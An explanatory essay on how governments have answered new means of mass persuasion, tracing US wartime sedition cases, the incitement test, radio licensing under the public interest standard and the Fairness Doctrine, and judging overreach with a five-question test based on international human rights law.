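# How governments have responded to new means of mass persuasion, from radio and cults to online extremism and AI

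## Mass persuasion and the tools governments use against it

Mass persuasion is an organised attempt to change what large numbers of people believe or do, through any medium or movement. Examples include wartime posters, radio sermons, election advertising, a religious group's recruiting and an armed group's videos. The term is neutral, since most mass persuasion is lawful and governments themselves do a good deal of it, for instance in vaccination campaigns. Since the 1910s governments have responded to each new form with some mixture of rebuttal, labelling, licensing, bans, prosecution and armed force. Some of these responses dealt with a real harm without doing too much harm of their own. Others were overreach, meaning they restricted more than the harm required, targeted opinions instead of acts, or left an independent court no way to undo them.

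Official documents alone rarely settle which is which, as an American dispute of 2026 illustrates. On 28 April the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US broadcasters, ordered eight television stations belonging to Disney's ABC network to apply for new licences within thirty days. The FCC's stated reason was unremarkable, an investigation into possible unlawful discrimination (FCC, 2026). But the renewals were not due to begin until at least 2028, and the order came one day after President Trump called for the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel to be fired (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). On 25 November a federal judge, Loren AliKhan, blocked the review as probable retaliation for protected speech. "This is not a close case," she wrote (Kunzelman and Bedayn, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*).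 The FCC says she is wrong on the facts and the law, and expects to win eventually.

### From wartime propaganda to AI

The power at issue in that dispute is almost a century old, and concern about persuasion has come in several overlapping waves since the First World War. In April 1917, a week after entering the war, the United States set up a Committee on Public Information to sell the war to its own citizens. Two months later Congress passed the Espionage Act, which prosecutors used to charge people who spoke against the war. Radio followed within a few years, and in 1924 the science editor Waldemar Kaempffert predicted that it would turn the whole continent "into a huge auditorium". Schulman (2023), in *Today's Media Landscape Took Root a Century Ago*, writes that many respectable Americans and city authorities feared that radio and film would prove subversive.

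Governments responded to radio with broadcast regulation, which lasted long enough to count as a wave of its own. Britain gave its airwaves to a single public corporation, the BBC. The United States licensed stations, and from 1927 regulators granted and renewed licences under the public interest standard, a test of whether a station serves the public. The early decisions looked technical because officials wanted to end interference. They favoured stations with the best equipment, created 40 exclusive "clear channels" and gave nearly all of them to commercial stations tied to the NBC and CBS networks. In the mid-1920s, about a third of stations had belonged to universities, churches and civic organisations. Schulman argues that the engineering rules secured commercial dominance of the air for generations, which suggests that a rule can determine who speaks even if it doesn't mention speech.

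The small, high-control religious and ideological groups of the 1970s to 1990s needed no mass medium because they persuaded people face to face, often in isolation. The public called them cults, a pejorative word; scholars prefer "new religious movements". Three disasters focused official attention on them: the deaths of more than 900 people at Jonestown, Guyana, in 1978, the siege near Waco, Texas, in 1993, and the nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

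Online extremism became the main worry in the mid-2010s, when the Islamic State was recruiting through social media. Governments had once dealt with a few dozen broadcasters, but now a handful of companies carried the words of billions of users. Governments began to impose removal duties, which legally require companies to take down certain content, often by a deadline. Laws against falsehood also multiplied. In *Disinformation and freedom of opinion and expression*, a report by the UN's independent expert on free speech, Khan (2021) counted at least 17 states that had passed laws against pandemic-related misinformation in a single year.

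AI systems are the newest means of mass persuasion. Since late 2022, public chatbots have let anyone produce persuasive text in any quantity, and a chatbot can also hold a separate conversation with each person. AI-generated persuasion means messages or conversations, produced by an AI system, that change people's beliefs or behaviour or that someone designed to do so. With earlier means of persuasion, a regulator could listen to the broadcast and a court could watch the video. A million private conversations contain no single message for an official to license, answer or take down, so several of the older tools are poorly suited to them.

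### The tools, from mildest to most severe

| Tool | What the state does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-speech | Answers persuasion with more speech instead of suppressing it | From 1981 a US government working group publicly exposed Soviet forgeries |
| Disclosure rule | Requires speakers to reveal who is speaking or how they made a message, without forbidding the message | The US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 makes agents of foreign powers register and label their material |
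| Prosecution of specific acts | Charges individuals with defined crimes, such as incitement, fraud or murder | Japan tried the leaders of the religious group Aum Shinrikyo for the Tokyo subway attack |
| Licensing | Makes official permission a condition of using a medium | US radio stations have needed a licence under the public interest standard since 1927 |
| Content duties | Tells a lawful speaker what to carry | The US Fairness Doctrine (1949 to 1987) made stations cover controversial issues and air opposing views |
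| Removal and blocking | Orders companies to take material down or cut off access to it | A European Union regulation of 2021 gives platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after an official order |
| Dissolving an organisation | Ends the legal existence of a party, association or religious body | West Germany's Constitutional Court banned the neo-Nazi Socialist Reich Party in 1952 |
| Force | Sends armed officers to raid, besiege or arrest | US federal agents besieged the Branch Davidians, a religious group, near Waco for 51 days |

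The ranking reflects how much lawful speech a tool tends to stop along with harmful speech, and how hard the damage is to reverse. Prosecution therefore ranks below licensing, even though prosecution can lead to prison and licensing usually results in a certificate. A prosecutor must prove to a court that a particular person did a particular thing, while a licensing authority has power over people who have done nothing yet and can use it before they speak.

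The ranking is only rough, because each tool has a mild and a harsh version. Prosecution is a narrow tool against murder but a very broad one against spreading "false news"; Khan considers criminal penalties for expression disproportionate in all but the most egregious cases. Removal can mean taking down one video or shutting off an entire national network. Governments in Belarus, Ethiopia and Myanmar, among others, have shut down the internet around elections, ostensibly to stop disinformation that might incite violence. Khan calls such shutdowns inherently disproportionate because they block every other use of the internet too, and adds that they hamper fact-finding and probably encourage rumours. A government's choice of tool therefore gives some indication of the risk of overreach but does not establish it.

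### Five questions for judging overreach

Five further questions do most of the work, whatever the decade or the medium:

1. Did the measure target acts or opinions?
2. Did the law define the measure narrowly?
3. Could an independent court undo it?
4. Had the government tried a milder tool?
5. Did officials later use the power for something else?

Some of these questions matter more than others. A measure that punishes opinions, or that no independent court can review, is overreach by definition. Answers to the other questions are evidence of whether the state restricted more than the harm required, and a single bad answer may be justified. For example, police facing an armed group that is about to kill people have little time to try milder measures such as leaflets first.

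International human rights law contains a similar test. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) allows a state to restrict expression only if the restriction has a basis in law (legality), serves one of a short list of purposes (legitimate aim), is needed for that purpose (necessity), and limits freedom no more than the purpose warrants (proportionality). The UN Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that oversees the Covenant, published the standard commentary, *General comment No. 34*, in 2011. It puts the burden of proof on the state, which has to show the precise threat in the individual case.

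**Acts or opinions.** Under the Covenant the right to hold an opinion is absolute, even in a state of emergency. Governments may restrict only its expression, and to show that a restriction is necessary, the UN Human Rights Committee requires them to establish "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat". Some speech, such as incitement, is itself an act, and legal systems draw the line in different places. Under the US incitement test, in force since 1969, the state may punish advocacy only if the speaker intends imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. The Rabat Plan of Action, a UN-backed guide to incitement to hatred which Khan recommends, uses six factors: context, the speaker's status, intent, content and form, reach, and likelihood of harm. Reach is relevant here because it allows the size of an audience to count against a speaker.

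Article 20 of the Covenant also requires states to prohibit propaganda for war and advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement, though these bans must still meet the conditions of Article 19. A state without any such bans therefore breaches the treaty unless it entered a reservation, as the United States did.

Absolute protection for opinion has a second, contested consequence. If nobody may coerce a person's opinions, persuaders themselves can violate the right. Khan accepts that people constantly influence one another and that this is part of being free, so she treats the knowledge and consent of the person influenced as the critical issue. She therefore classes recommendation algorithms and microtargeting (aiming messages at people using their personal data) with indoctrination and "brainwashing" when they work without a person's knowledge or consent. The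 principle is attractive, but its limits are unclear. Few people know why they see a particular advertisement, and a right that permits no exceptions is poorly suited to regulating advertising.

The condition of legality requires a **narrow definition**. A law must be precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and the UN Human Rights Committee adds that it may not give officials "unfettered discretion". Global Partners Digital's *A framework for analysing disinformation laws and policies* (2023), a checklist built on the same test, lists "false news" and "non-objective information" as terms that are too vague. Khan criticises Singapore's law on online falsehoods as circular because it defines a false statement as one that "is false or misleading". Courts in Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe have struck down older false-news offences. Khan accepts that a state may forbid lies about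 the integrity of a vote, provided the ban is narrow, limited in time and does not restrict political debate.

**An independent court.** Judicial review is not one of the four conditions, but the Covenant separately entitles anyone whose rights a state violates to an effective remedy, and the conditions mean little unless someone outside the government can enforce them. A court's speed matters as much as its jurisdiction. An Indonesian court ruled that an internet shutdown in Papua and West Papua had been excessive and unnecessary, but only months after it happened. Almost seven months passed between the order and the injunction in the ABC case. The former prosecutor Dave Aronberg told Commander that the threat alone "may have already done its job", whether or not ABC ever forfeits a licence.

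Whether a milder tool would work bears on both necessity and proportionality. The UN Human Rights Committee requires a state to use the least intrusive instrument among those that might achieve the protective purpose. It found that a ban on commercial advertising in one language failed this test, because the authorities could have protected the other language without restricting expression. When a Canadian teacher published material hostile to a religious community, the Committee accepted the teacher's transfer to a post outside the classroom. The legal standard is slightly easier on governments than the question in the list, since a state need not try a milder tool that plainly would not work. *ABC Says FCC Used License Renewals to Retaliate Against Disney* (Katz, 2026) reports that ABC argued in its own case that the FCC had bypassed less intrusive options.

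**Later use.** Officials may apply a restriction only for the purpose the law gives it. This is the only question that cannot be answered when a law passes. The answer depends on how the law is used, so a law can look sound for decades and then fail. The question also partly covers the legitimate-aim condition, which has no separate question because nearly every government can name a legitimate aim. The permitted aims are the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and morals. Khan points out that suppressing falsehood as such is not among them, and the UN Human Rights Committee holds that penalising a media outlet solely for criticising the government can never be necessary. Governments seldom announce that they are doing this, so how they use a power over the years is better evidence of their aim than the law's preamble.

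The Covenant's conditions did not bind the governments of 1917 or 1927, and American courts still decide such cases under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. They are useful for the older cases, though, because they provide a common standard for comparing measures that countries took under different constitutions.

### Five views of what a state may do

People who accept all five questions disagree about the answers, partly on principle and partly over how strong persuasion is and whether suppression works. Civil libertarians, especially in the American tradition, argue that the state should punish acts and leave persuasion alone, because officials cannot reliably tell dangerous ideas from unwelcome ones. Defenders of broadcast regulation want the state to license a powerful medium in the public interest when few people can own it and nearly everyone hears it. Supporters of militant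 democracy believe a democracy may restrict the freedoms of people who use them to abolish it, including by banning propaganda and movements that threaten it. Many former members of high-control groups and their families want the state to protect people from such groups, because they believe consent obtained through isolation and pressure is not free. Some governments, most of them European, want to make online platforms remove extremist material because it can reach millions of people before any court has looked at it.

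## The view that the state should punish acts and leave persuasion alone

Civil libertarians who hold this view would punish speech only when it is about to set off a crime. Their case is largely a reaction to the First World War, when the United States jailed people for opposing the war and then spent fifteen years commuting their sentences and pardoning them.

### Prison for opposing the war

The Espionage Act of June 1917 made it a crime in wartime to cause disloyalty in the armed forces, to obstruct recruiting, or to spread false reports meant to hinder the military. The maximum sentence was twenty years. On paper the law punished acts, but judges applied the bad tendency test, which allowed a conviction if the natural and probable effect of someone's words was to produce the result Congress had forbidden. Even a true statement about the war could lead to a conviction if it might cause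 a young man to dodge the draft.

In April 1918 a mob in Collinsville, Illinois, lynched a German immigrant it suspected of disloyalty. The Justice Department warned that more lynchings would follow until it had the power to punish "disloyal utterances". Within a month Congress passed the Sedition Act, which covered "disloyal, profane, scurrilous, or abusive language" about the government, the Constitution or the armed forces. Federal prosecutors charged 2,168 people under the Espionage and Sedition Acts and convicted 1,055, according to *World War I* (2022), a history by the American free-speech group FIRE. None of the wartime convictions under the Espionage Act was for spying or sabotage, according to the encyclopedia entry *Espionage Act (1917) and Sedition Act (1918)*.

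Three of these prosecutions reached the Supreme Court in 1919 and became the ones usually cited. Charles Schenck was general secretary of the Socialist Party in Philadelphia, and in August 1917 his committee ordered 15,000 leaflets for men draft boards had already accepted. Teaching American History's *Schenck v. United States* quotes the leaflet's claim that a conscript is "little better than a convict". Prosecutors charged Schenck and a colleague, Elizabeth Baer, with conspiring to cause insubordination and obstruct recruiting. Both got six months, according to the National Constitution Center's *Schenck v. United States*.

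Eugene Debs, who had won nearly a million votes as the Socialist candidate for president in 1912, received a ten-year prison sentence for a speech he gave in Canton, Ohio, in June 1918. He told the crowd that they were "fit for something better than slavery and cannon fodder", but took care not to advise anyone to break the law. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction anyway, on the ground that the speech would probably tend to obstruct military recruiting.

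Jacob Abrams and four other Russian immigrants printed 5,000 leaflets, in English and Yiddish, against President Wilson's decision to send troops to Russia, and threw some of them out of a window in New York. The leaflets called for a general strike, which the majority opinion in *Abrams v. United States* (Teaching American History) treats as a plan to stop munitions production during a war. Goldstein's *Mollie Steimer* recounts that three defendants were sentenced to twenty years and a fourth, Steimer, to fifteen.

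Hardly any of these people served a full term. President Harding commuted Debs's sentence in December 1921, after Debs had run for president again from his cell. The government released Steimer and three of the others that same year on condition that they move to Soviet Russia and never return. The Soviet government arrested Steimer twice and expelled her in 1923. In 1933 President Roosevelt pardoned everyone who had completed a sentence for this kind of speech and restored their civil rights (*Statement on the Christmas Amnesty Proclamation*). He did not admit that the punishments had been a mistake, though civil libertarians tend to read the pardons that way. He wrote that an emergency had "made it necessary to punish them".

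### From Holmes's dissent to Lamont

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote the opinions that sent Schenck and Debs to prison. In *Schenck* he asked whether the words created "a clear and present danger" of an evil that Congress may prevent. The test sounds protective, but it did not protect any defendant that spring. Over the summer several people he respected, including the judge Learned Hand and the Harvard law professor Zechariah Chafee, told him he was wrong (Hudson's *Politics of dissent during World War I* describes the correspondence). In November he dissented in *Abrams*, and Justice Louis Brandeis joined him.

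Holmes (1919), in *Abrams v. United States Dissent*, wrote that the defendants had "as much right to publish" their leaflets as the government had to publish the Constitution. Legally, he argued that only a present danger of immediate evil, or an intent to bring it about, justifies punishing an opinion, and that "Congress certainly cannot forbid all effort to change the mind of the country." Philosophically, he conceded that persecuting opponents is perfectly logical if you are sure you are right. But he argued that people who know how many confident beliefs have collapsed should prefer "free trade in ideas" and let opinions compete for acceptance. This argument depends partly on audiences being wise, but more on officials being fallible.

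Another weakness of Holmes's dissent is that, taken alone, it is most useful to speakers who are unlikely to persuade anyone. Holmes thought it obvious that a "silly leaflet by an unknown man" endangered nothing, but in the same dissent he wrote that he had never seen reason to doubt the decision against Debs, who was well known.

In 1927 Brandeis argued for a stricter test of when the state may punish speech. California had convicted Anita Whitney for helping to organise the Communist Labor Party, whose programme advocated unlawful force. The Court upheld the conviction, and Brandeis agreed with the result because Whitney had not raised the right constitutional argument at her trial. *Free Speech and World War II* (Stone, 2023) quotes at length from his separate opinion, which Holmes joined and which reads like a dissent. Brandeis argued that fear of serious injury is not enough to justify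 suppressing speech ("Men feared witches and burned women"). There must be reasonable ground to believe that the danger is both serious and imminent, and if there is time to answer a falsehood, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence".

Under Brandeis's test, the speaker's talent matters much less than whether anyone can reply before the harm happens. Even a brilliant agitator with a huge following keeps full protection as long as someone can reply in time. Brandeis also predicted that repression breeds hate and that hate threatens stable government. California's governor pardoned Whitney within weeks and cited the Brandeis opinion, according to Milestone Documents' *Whitney v. California*.

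*Near v. Minnesota* (1931) concerned a different power, stopping speech in advance. Jay Near ran a Minneapolis weekly that accused local officials of protecting gangsters, in viciously antisemitic terms. A state law let judges close any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and a judge closed Near's. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. It held that officials could sue Near for libel after publication, but the state could not suppress issues he had not yet written. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes allowed a few exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. Broadcasters have never had quite this much protection.

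The Court did not move steadily in one direction. In 1951 it upheld the convictions of the Communist Party's leaders for conspiring to advocate the overthrow of the government, reasoning that the government could act against a grave enough danger before it was imminent. But in 1965 it protected people's right to receive foreign propaganda. A 1962 law had told the Post Office to hold unsealed mail from abroad that officials judged to be "communist political propaganda", and to deliver it only if the addressee returned a card requesting it. Corliss Lamont, a pamphlet publisher, sued after the Post Office held a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to him.

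The justices ruled for him unanimously in *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, the first time the Court had struck down a federal law for violating freedom of speech. Justice William O. Douglas reasoned that people in sensitive jobs, such as teachers without tenure, would be afraid to put their names to such a request. Justice William Brennan added that free expression would mean little in "a barren marketplace of ideas that had only sellers and no buyers". Although the Chinese government had no First Amendment rights, Lamont's own rights as a reader were enough to decide the case.

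### How the incitement test works

The modern rule comes from the case of Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio who invited a television reporter to a rally in 1964. Hooded men burned a cross, and Brandenburg told the camera that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government went on suppressing white people. Ohio sentenced him to one to ten years in prison for advocating violence. In 1969 the Supreme Court threw out the conviction and overruled *Whitney*. The National Constitution Center credits Brandeis's 1927 opinion in *Whitney* as the foundation of the rule.

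*Brandenburg v. Ohio* set the incitement test's conditions of intent, imminence and likelihood. The Court now required both danger and intent, where Holmes had accepted either. However, it dropped Brandeis's demand that the threatened harm be serious.

Schenck's leaflet is a good example to run through the test, because the Court of 1919 thought it plainly criminal.

- **Lawless action.** The only step the leaflet clearly recommends is joining a campaign to repeal the draft, which is legal. Suppose, though, that a jury reads "Do not submit to intimidation" as advice to refuse service.
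- **Intent.** Prosecutors could probably prove this. Holmes reasoned that nobody posts leaflets to draftees without hoping for some effect on them.
- **Imminence.** Here the case fails. A man opened the envelope at home, before he had to report for duty, with time to talk to his family and to hear the government's side, which was hard to avoid in 1917.
- **Likelihood.** The prosecution never had to show that a single recipient refused to serve, because in 1919 the attempt was enough. Today it would need evidence that refusal was a probable result.

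Schenck could go to prison if he stood outside an induction centre and shouted at a crowd of angry draftees to storm the doors as the front row started to move, even though his politics would be the same. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Court confirmed how much timing matters. It reversed the conviction of a protester who had shouted, as police cleared a street, that the crowd would take it back later, because "later" was too indefinite.

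### Axis radio in the Second World War

Supporters of this view like to cite the Second World War as evidence that a democracy can follow such a rule under real pressure. In 1940 Attorney General Robert Jackson told federal prosecutors to pursue "overt acts, not the expression of opinion". His successor, Francis Biddle, dropped charges against several men in Los Angeles who had praised Hitler just after Pearl Harbor. Stone reports that federal prosecutors indicted some 200 people under the speech laws during the whole war, roughly a tenth of the First World War figure. The comparison somewhat overstates the government's restraint, because there was much less dissent to prosecute after Pearl Harbor.

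Foreign radio was a harder test of this view. Germany broadcast to Americans by shortwave, using announcers with American accents. From November 1939, researchers at the Princeton Listening Center transcribed and analysed the broadcasts with Rockefeller Foundation money, and a former staff member based a popular book on the transcripts (Rolo, 1942, *Radio Goes To War*). The FCC took over in February 1941 with its own monitoring service, which listened to broadcasts from Japan at a farmhouse in Portland, Oregon (CIA, *FBIS Against the Axis*). The monitoring was partly for rebuttal, but the Justice Department also wanted to know whether Axis agents were receiving instructions over the air (mountainrunner, *From the past*).

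During World War II, American officials discouraged people from listening to German broadcasts but did not jam them, while Germany made listening to foreign stations a crime. In 1942 FCC engineers identified as German a station that hid its origin behind the call letters DEBUNK, within months of its first broadcast. The historians Ann Pfau and David Hochfelder describe this history in The Hill's *Difference between World War II and today*, and they are less optimistic about counter-speech than most civil libertarians. Wartime "rumor clinics", which printed false rumours in order to refute them, may have spread the rumours further.

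This is useful but limited evidence for the general view, because leaving hostile broadcasters alone carried fairly little risk. A 1941 estimate put the audience for European broadcasts at five to ten per cent of American adults, with far fewer regular listeners, and those people read more widely than average. The broadcasters were also competing with the entire American press.

The government showed less restraint towards Americans who said similar things. Roosevelt had pardoned the previous generation of offenders in 1933, but by 1942 he was asking Biddle, "when are you going to indict the seditionists?" Biddle gave in. William Dudley Pelley, an admirer of Hitler who published a small magazine, got fifteen years under the clause against false statements, for claims that included calling the country "bankrupt". The old bad tendency standard had fallen out of favour by then, so prosecutors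 treated hostile opinions as false statements of fact, a danger Khan still sees in "false news" laws. Biddle also barred from the mails the magazine of Father Charles Coughlin, a radio priest with tens of millions of listeners. He then had the Catholic Church silence Coughlin to avoid a trial that would make him a martyr.

Another weakness of a rule that the state may punish only acts is that it doesn't enforce itself. Almost everyone breaks some law, so officials can still single people out for their opinions. States broke up the German-American Bund, a Nazi-style organisation, partly by pursuing it for tax, financial and zoning violations. Those laws were neutral, but officials chose the target for its opinions.

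### Disclosure and the case of W. E. B. Du Bois

Civil libertarians are divided over disclosure rules. Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act in 1938, after House investigators examined Nazi propaganda in the United States. The act covers people who do political or publicity work in the country at the request, or under the direction or control, of a foreign government, party or other foreign principal. They must register, today with the Justice Department, and report whom they work for, what they do and what they are paid. Material they distribute to the public must state its source. Diplomats, ordinary commerce and genuine religious or academic work are exempt. Wilful violations are punishable by up to five years in prison.

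Supporters think the Foreign Agents Registration Act mild because it bans no message. A labelled pamphlet gives readers more information than an unlabelled one, which is close to what Brandeis meant by more speech. He had written in 1913, about bankers, that sunlight is "the best of disinfectants". Hidden foreign propaganda was also a real problem. Before Pearl Harbor a German agent, George Sylvester Viereck, got isolationist material into the Congressional Record and had it posted to the public at government expense under a congressman's free-mailing privilege. He had registered under the act but concealed much of this work. The Supreme Court reversed his first conviction because the law at the time did not clearly require him to report what he did on his own account, but a second jury convicted him.

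The sceptics' best precedent is *Lamont*. The 1962 postal law, which took its definition of propaganda from the 1938 act, didn't ban anything either, but the Court saw that a small official burden can frighten people off. It was more relaxed in 1987, in *Meese v. Keene*, when a California politician objected that the 1938 act classed three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain as "political propaganda". A majority upheld the term because anyone could still show the films and add an explanation. The cases seem to differ in who carries the burden, since the postal law made private readers identify themselves to the government, while the 1938 act puts the duty on the foreign principal's agent. Congress replaced the phrase "political propaganda" in 1995. The same argument has now restarted over labels for AI-generated messages.

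Sceptics worry most about who counts as an agent. In 1950 the Black scholar and civil rights leader W. E. B. Du Bois chaired the Peace Information Center in New York, which collected signatures for the Stockholm Appeal, an international petition to ban atomic weapons. The Justice Department told the center to register as the agent of the peace movement's committee in Paris. Du Bois and his colleagues refused, saying they were Americans expressing their own opinions, and closed the center that October. A grand jury indicted them anyway in February 1951. Officers handcuffed Du Bois, who was 82, at his arraignment.

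The trial that November was short. The judge acquitted all the defendants before the jury could deliberate, because the government had not shown that the center acted for the Paris committee. An independent court had ended the prosecution, but the organisation was already gone, and the State Department denied Du Bois a passport for years afterwards. The case depended on the difference between agreeing with a foreign group and working for it, and a statute that covers anyone who acts at a foreigner's "request" leaves prosecutors a lot of room to treat one as the other. At present, policy is part of what limits them. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to reserve criminal charges under the act for conduct resembling traditional espionage, but a successor can withdraw that instruction.

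### When rebuttal comes too late

American anti-fascists thought Holmes's test dangerously naive as early as the 1930s. They argued that propaganda could slowly prepare the way for a fascist movement, and that the state should stop it before the danger became immediate. The imminence requirement lets police arrest someone who tells a crowd to attack, but not someone who spent ten years persuading that crowd that their neighbours were vermin. Rebuttal also works only if people can hear it, and in 1994 many Rwandans heard only one side, from a radio station that urged them to kill.

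Civil libertarians have a fairly good answer to the problem of speed. Brandeis recommended more speech only where there is time for it. A broadcast that tells armed men where to find their victims is intended and likely to cause immediate killing, so the test permits the state to act. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives a similar answer for illegal conduct online. It says the state should find and prosecute the perpetrators instead of making platforms erase the evidence. That works less well when the perpetrator is anonymous or in another country.

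*Censorship enables authoritarianism*, by the blogger mountainrunner, argues that American officials drew from twelve years of Nazi rule the lesson that the regime's lies worked because it had first removed everyone who could contradict them. On this account, a government with the power to silence dangerous speakers is the most likely reason an audience would hear only one voice. This seems right about Germany after 1933, but it doesn't explain how the Nazis won so many votes while their rivals were still publishing. It also offers little help to a village where the only radio transmitter belongs to the people doing the killing.

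The remaining case is slow persuasion, which succeeds in the open even though opponents are free to reply. Holmes addressed it in his dissent in *Gitlow v. New York* (1925). If the community was destined to accept the case for proletarian dictatorship, he wrote, the only meaning of free speech was that its advocates should have their chance. Brandeis was more hopeful and expected discussion to be enough protection in ordinary circumstances. His version is more appealing but, unlike Holmes's, it depends on a factual claim about how audiences respond to discussion.

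## The view that a powerful medium should be licensed in the public interest

Brandeis's remedy of more speech works only if people who want to reply have somewhere to do so. In print they usually did, because anyone who could pay a printer could answer a pamphlet. But two radio stations using the same frequency in the same area drowned each other out. Defenders of broadcast regulation therefore argue that if a government has to choose who may broadcast, it can fairly expect those it chooses to serve everyone else.

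### Why governments licensed radio and not newspapers

The United States began with a nearly open system, more or less by accident. Congress had written the Radio Act of 1912 with ships' telegraphs in mind. Stations needed a licence, but a court decided that the Secretary of Commerce had to give one to every applicant who met the terms. By November 1925 the 89 broadcasting frequencies were full, and the secretary, Herbert Hoover, stopped admitting new stations. In April 1926 a federal court ruled that he could not hold a station to particular hours or a particular channel, and in July the Justice Department told him that he could not limit its power either. Hoover gave up, and some 200 new stations soon went on the air while others changed frequency whenever they liked, as Kahn recounts in *Documents of American Broadcasting*. By 1927, 732 stations were trying to use 90 channels, according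 to the American Historical Association's *How Far Should the Government Control Radio?* (1946), a discussion pamphlet for soldiers.

Someone had to allocate frequencies to prevent interference, but a purely technical office could have done that. Governments went further for two reasons. There were more applicants than channels, and engineering alone often gave officials no basis for choosing among them. Officials also feared a single voice that reached everyone at once. In 1941 James Lawrence Fly, who chaired the FCC, called radio "the most potent of all instruments for the projection of speech to the millions" (quoted by the historian John, 2025). Newspapers seemed less dangerous because there were so many of them. *Comparative Media Regulation in the United States and Europe* (2020) gives this as the general reason democracies regulated broadcasting heavily and left print mostly alone.

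### How the Radio Act of 1927 worked

The U.S. Congress' *United States Radio Act of 1927* (1927), which President Coolidge signed that February, kept the channels under government control and gave private licensees only temporary use of them. The president appointed the five members of the new Federal Radio Commission (FRC), the forerunner of the FCC, and at most three could belong to one party.

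An applicant filed a sworn statement about citizenship, character, finances, technical ability and the purposes of the station, and gave up any claim to own a frequency. The FRC had to grant the licence if it found that this would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", and had to hold a hearing before refusing one. A licence lasted three years at most, and at first usually 90 days. To renew it, the station had to meet the same test. Anyone the FRC refused could appeal to a federal court in Washington.

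The hearing and the appeal were real safeguards, but the broadcaster, unlike a defendant in a prosecution, bore the burden of proof. In 1930 Congress also told the court to accept the FRC's findings of fact unless they were arbitrary.

Congress took the phrase "public interest" from the law on public utilities and never defined it. The FRC also declined to define it precisely, telling critics that it was no less clear than "unfair methods of competition", which the Supreme Court had upheld. In July 1928, the FRC used the standard to make 164 stations justify their existence. Sixty-two of them disappeared, and fewer than half of the 164 came through unharmed. The FRC explained that the test was comparative, so a station giving a decent service could still lose its place to a better one.

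Section 29 of the same act denied the FRC any "power of censorship" and forbade it to interfere with free speech by radio. The FRC's lawyers argued that it could still judge a station's programmes, because censorship means vetting a broadcast in advance, whereas a renewal hearing covers only what a station has already aired. *Near v. Minnesota* relied on the same distinction, but it is less convincing for radio. Every broadcaster knows the date of its next review, and a station that loses its licence goes off the air, whereas a newspaper that loses a libel suit can publish again the next day.

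In its 1929 statement in the *Great Lakes* case, the FRC wrote that the air had no room for every religious, political or economic school of thought to have its own station. It called stations that existed to promote a creed "propaganda stations", without meaning the term as an insult, and said they would get the less desirable frequencies. The better ones would go to general stations, which were to offer a balanced mix of programmes and air opposing views. Commercial stations counted as general even though they depended on advertisers. The FRC argued that broadcasting could not survive without advertising, and that listeners recognise an advertisement while "propaganda is difficult to recognize". The act already required stations to announce who had paid for a programme, so the FRC could have applied a disclosure rule to propaganda too, but instead it ranked stations partly by whether they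 had a point of view.

### The goat-gland doctor

The case of John Brinkley is the best argument for the public interest standard. Brinkley had bought his medical degrees from diploma mills and ran a hospital in Milford, Kansas. He implanted goat glands in men who wanted to recover their sexual powers, and he advertised the operation on his own radio station, KFKB, which was among the most popular in the country.

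Brinkley made money from medicines as well as from the operation. Three times a day he read out letters from listeners he had never met, diagnosed the writers on the air and prescribed his own medicines by number. Druggists sold these, and a fee on each sale went to the station. On 1 April 1930 he dealt with 44 patients and told 34 of them to buy between one and four of his preparations. He told a woman who hoped to have a child after losing an ovary to take Women's Tonic numbers 50, 67 and 61 for three months. Over three months that spring, the station took in $37,901, about nine-tenths of it from Brinkley's hospital and the druggists.

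In June 1930 the FRC voted three to two not to renew the licence, on the grounds that Brinkley ran the station for himself and that his diagnoses endangered public health. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in February 1931, ruling that the FRC had merely taken note of the station's past conduct, "which is not censorship".

This looks like a sound decision. The harm was physical and specific, and commissioners could see it without disapproving of anyone's opinions. But taking away the station may not have been the mildest tool available, since prescribing by post is primarily a medical offence. Kansas did eventually revoke Brinkley's medical licence, in 1930 according to Revolutions in Communication and in 1935 according to Kahn. After losing KFKB, he went on broadcasting to Americans from Mexico for another decade. In 1932 the same court extended the precedent beyond physical harm,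 citing it to uphold the refusal of a licence to Robert Shuler, a Los Angeles preacher whose offence was mostly what he had said about other people.

### Rules meant to secure balance

Refusing a licence is a crude way to influence what listeners hear, so regulators also tried to set rules for stations they intended to leave on the air. The FCC made its strictest attempt in January 1941. Station WAAB in Boston had broadcast editorials for its favoured candidates and causes in 1937 and much of 1938. The FCC renewed its licence only after the owner swore that the editorials had stopped, and declared that "the broadcaster cannot be an advocate". Broadcasters took this ruling, known as the Mayflower doctrine, as a complete ban on editorials. Nobody challenged it in court, partly because WAAB had won and few other stations wanted to editorialise.

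The Mayflower doctrine seems a clear overreach, since it stopped a lawful speaker from stating a view at all. After hearing 49 witnesses, the FCC replaced it in 1949 with what became the Fairness Doctrine. Stations could now editorialise, because the FCC thought an open partisan less dangerous than a hidden one. In return they took on two duties, which the U.S. Supreme Court later summarised as covering public issues adequately and reflecting opposing views accurately.

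The duties were looser than people often assume. A station did not have to give each side the same number of minutes. It chose the issues, the format and the speakers, and could go ahead without a side that refused to take part. But it did have to look for opposing views, not just wait for complaints. The FCC promised to judge a station's whole record and to forgive honest mistakes. Its own example of a clear breach was a station that gave airtime only to supporters of a bill before Congress, which an official could recognize without taking a view on the bill.

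Commissioner Frieda Hennock dissented. She wanted impartial broadcasting as much as her colleagues did, but she thought the new rule was unenforceable. The FCC had no way to monitor stations, and its only penalty was to take away the licence, possibly years later. She would have kept the ban on editorials until the FCC had a better way to enforce impartiality. Her criticism of the rule was stronger than her case for keeping the ban. Regulators hardly ever use a penalty that severe, but a station's lawyers still have to worry about it.

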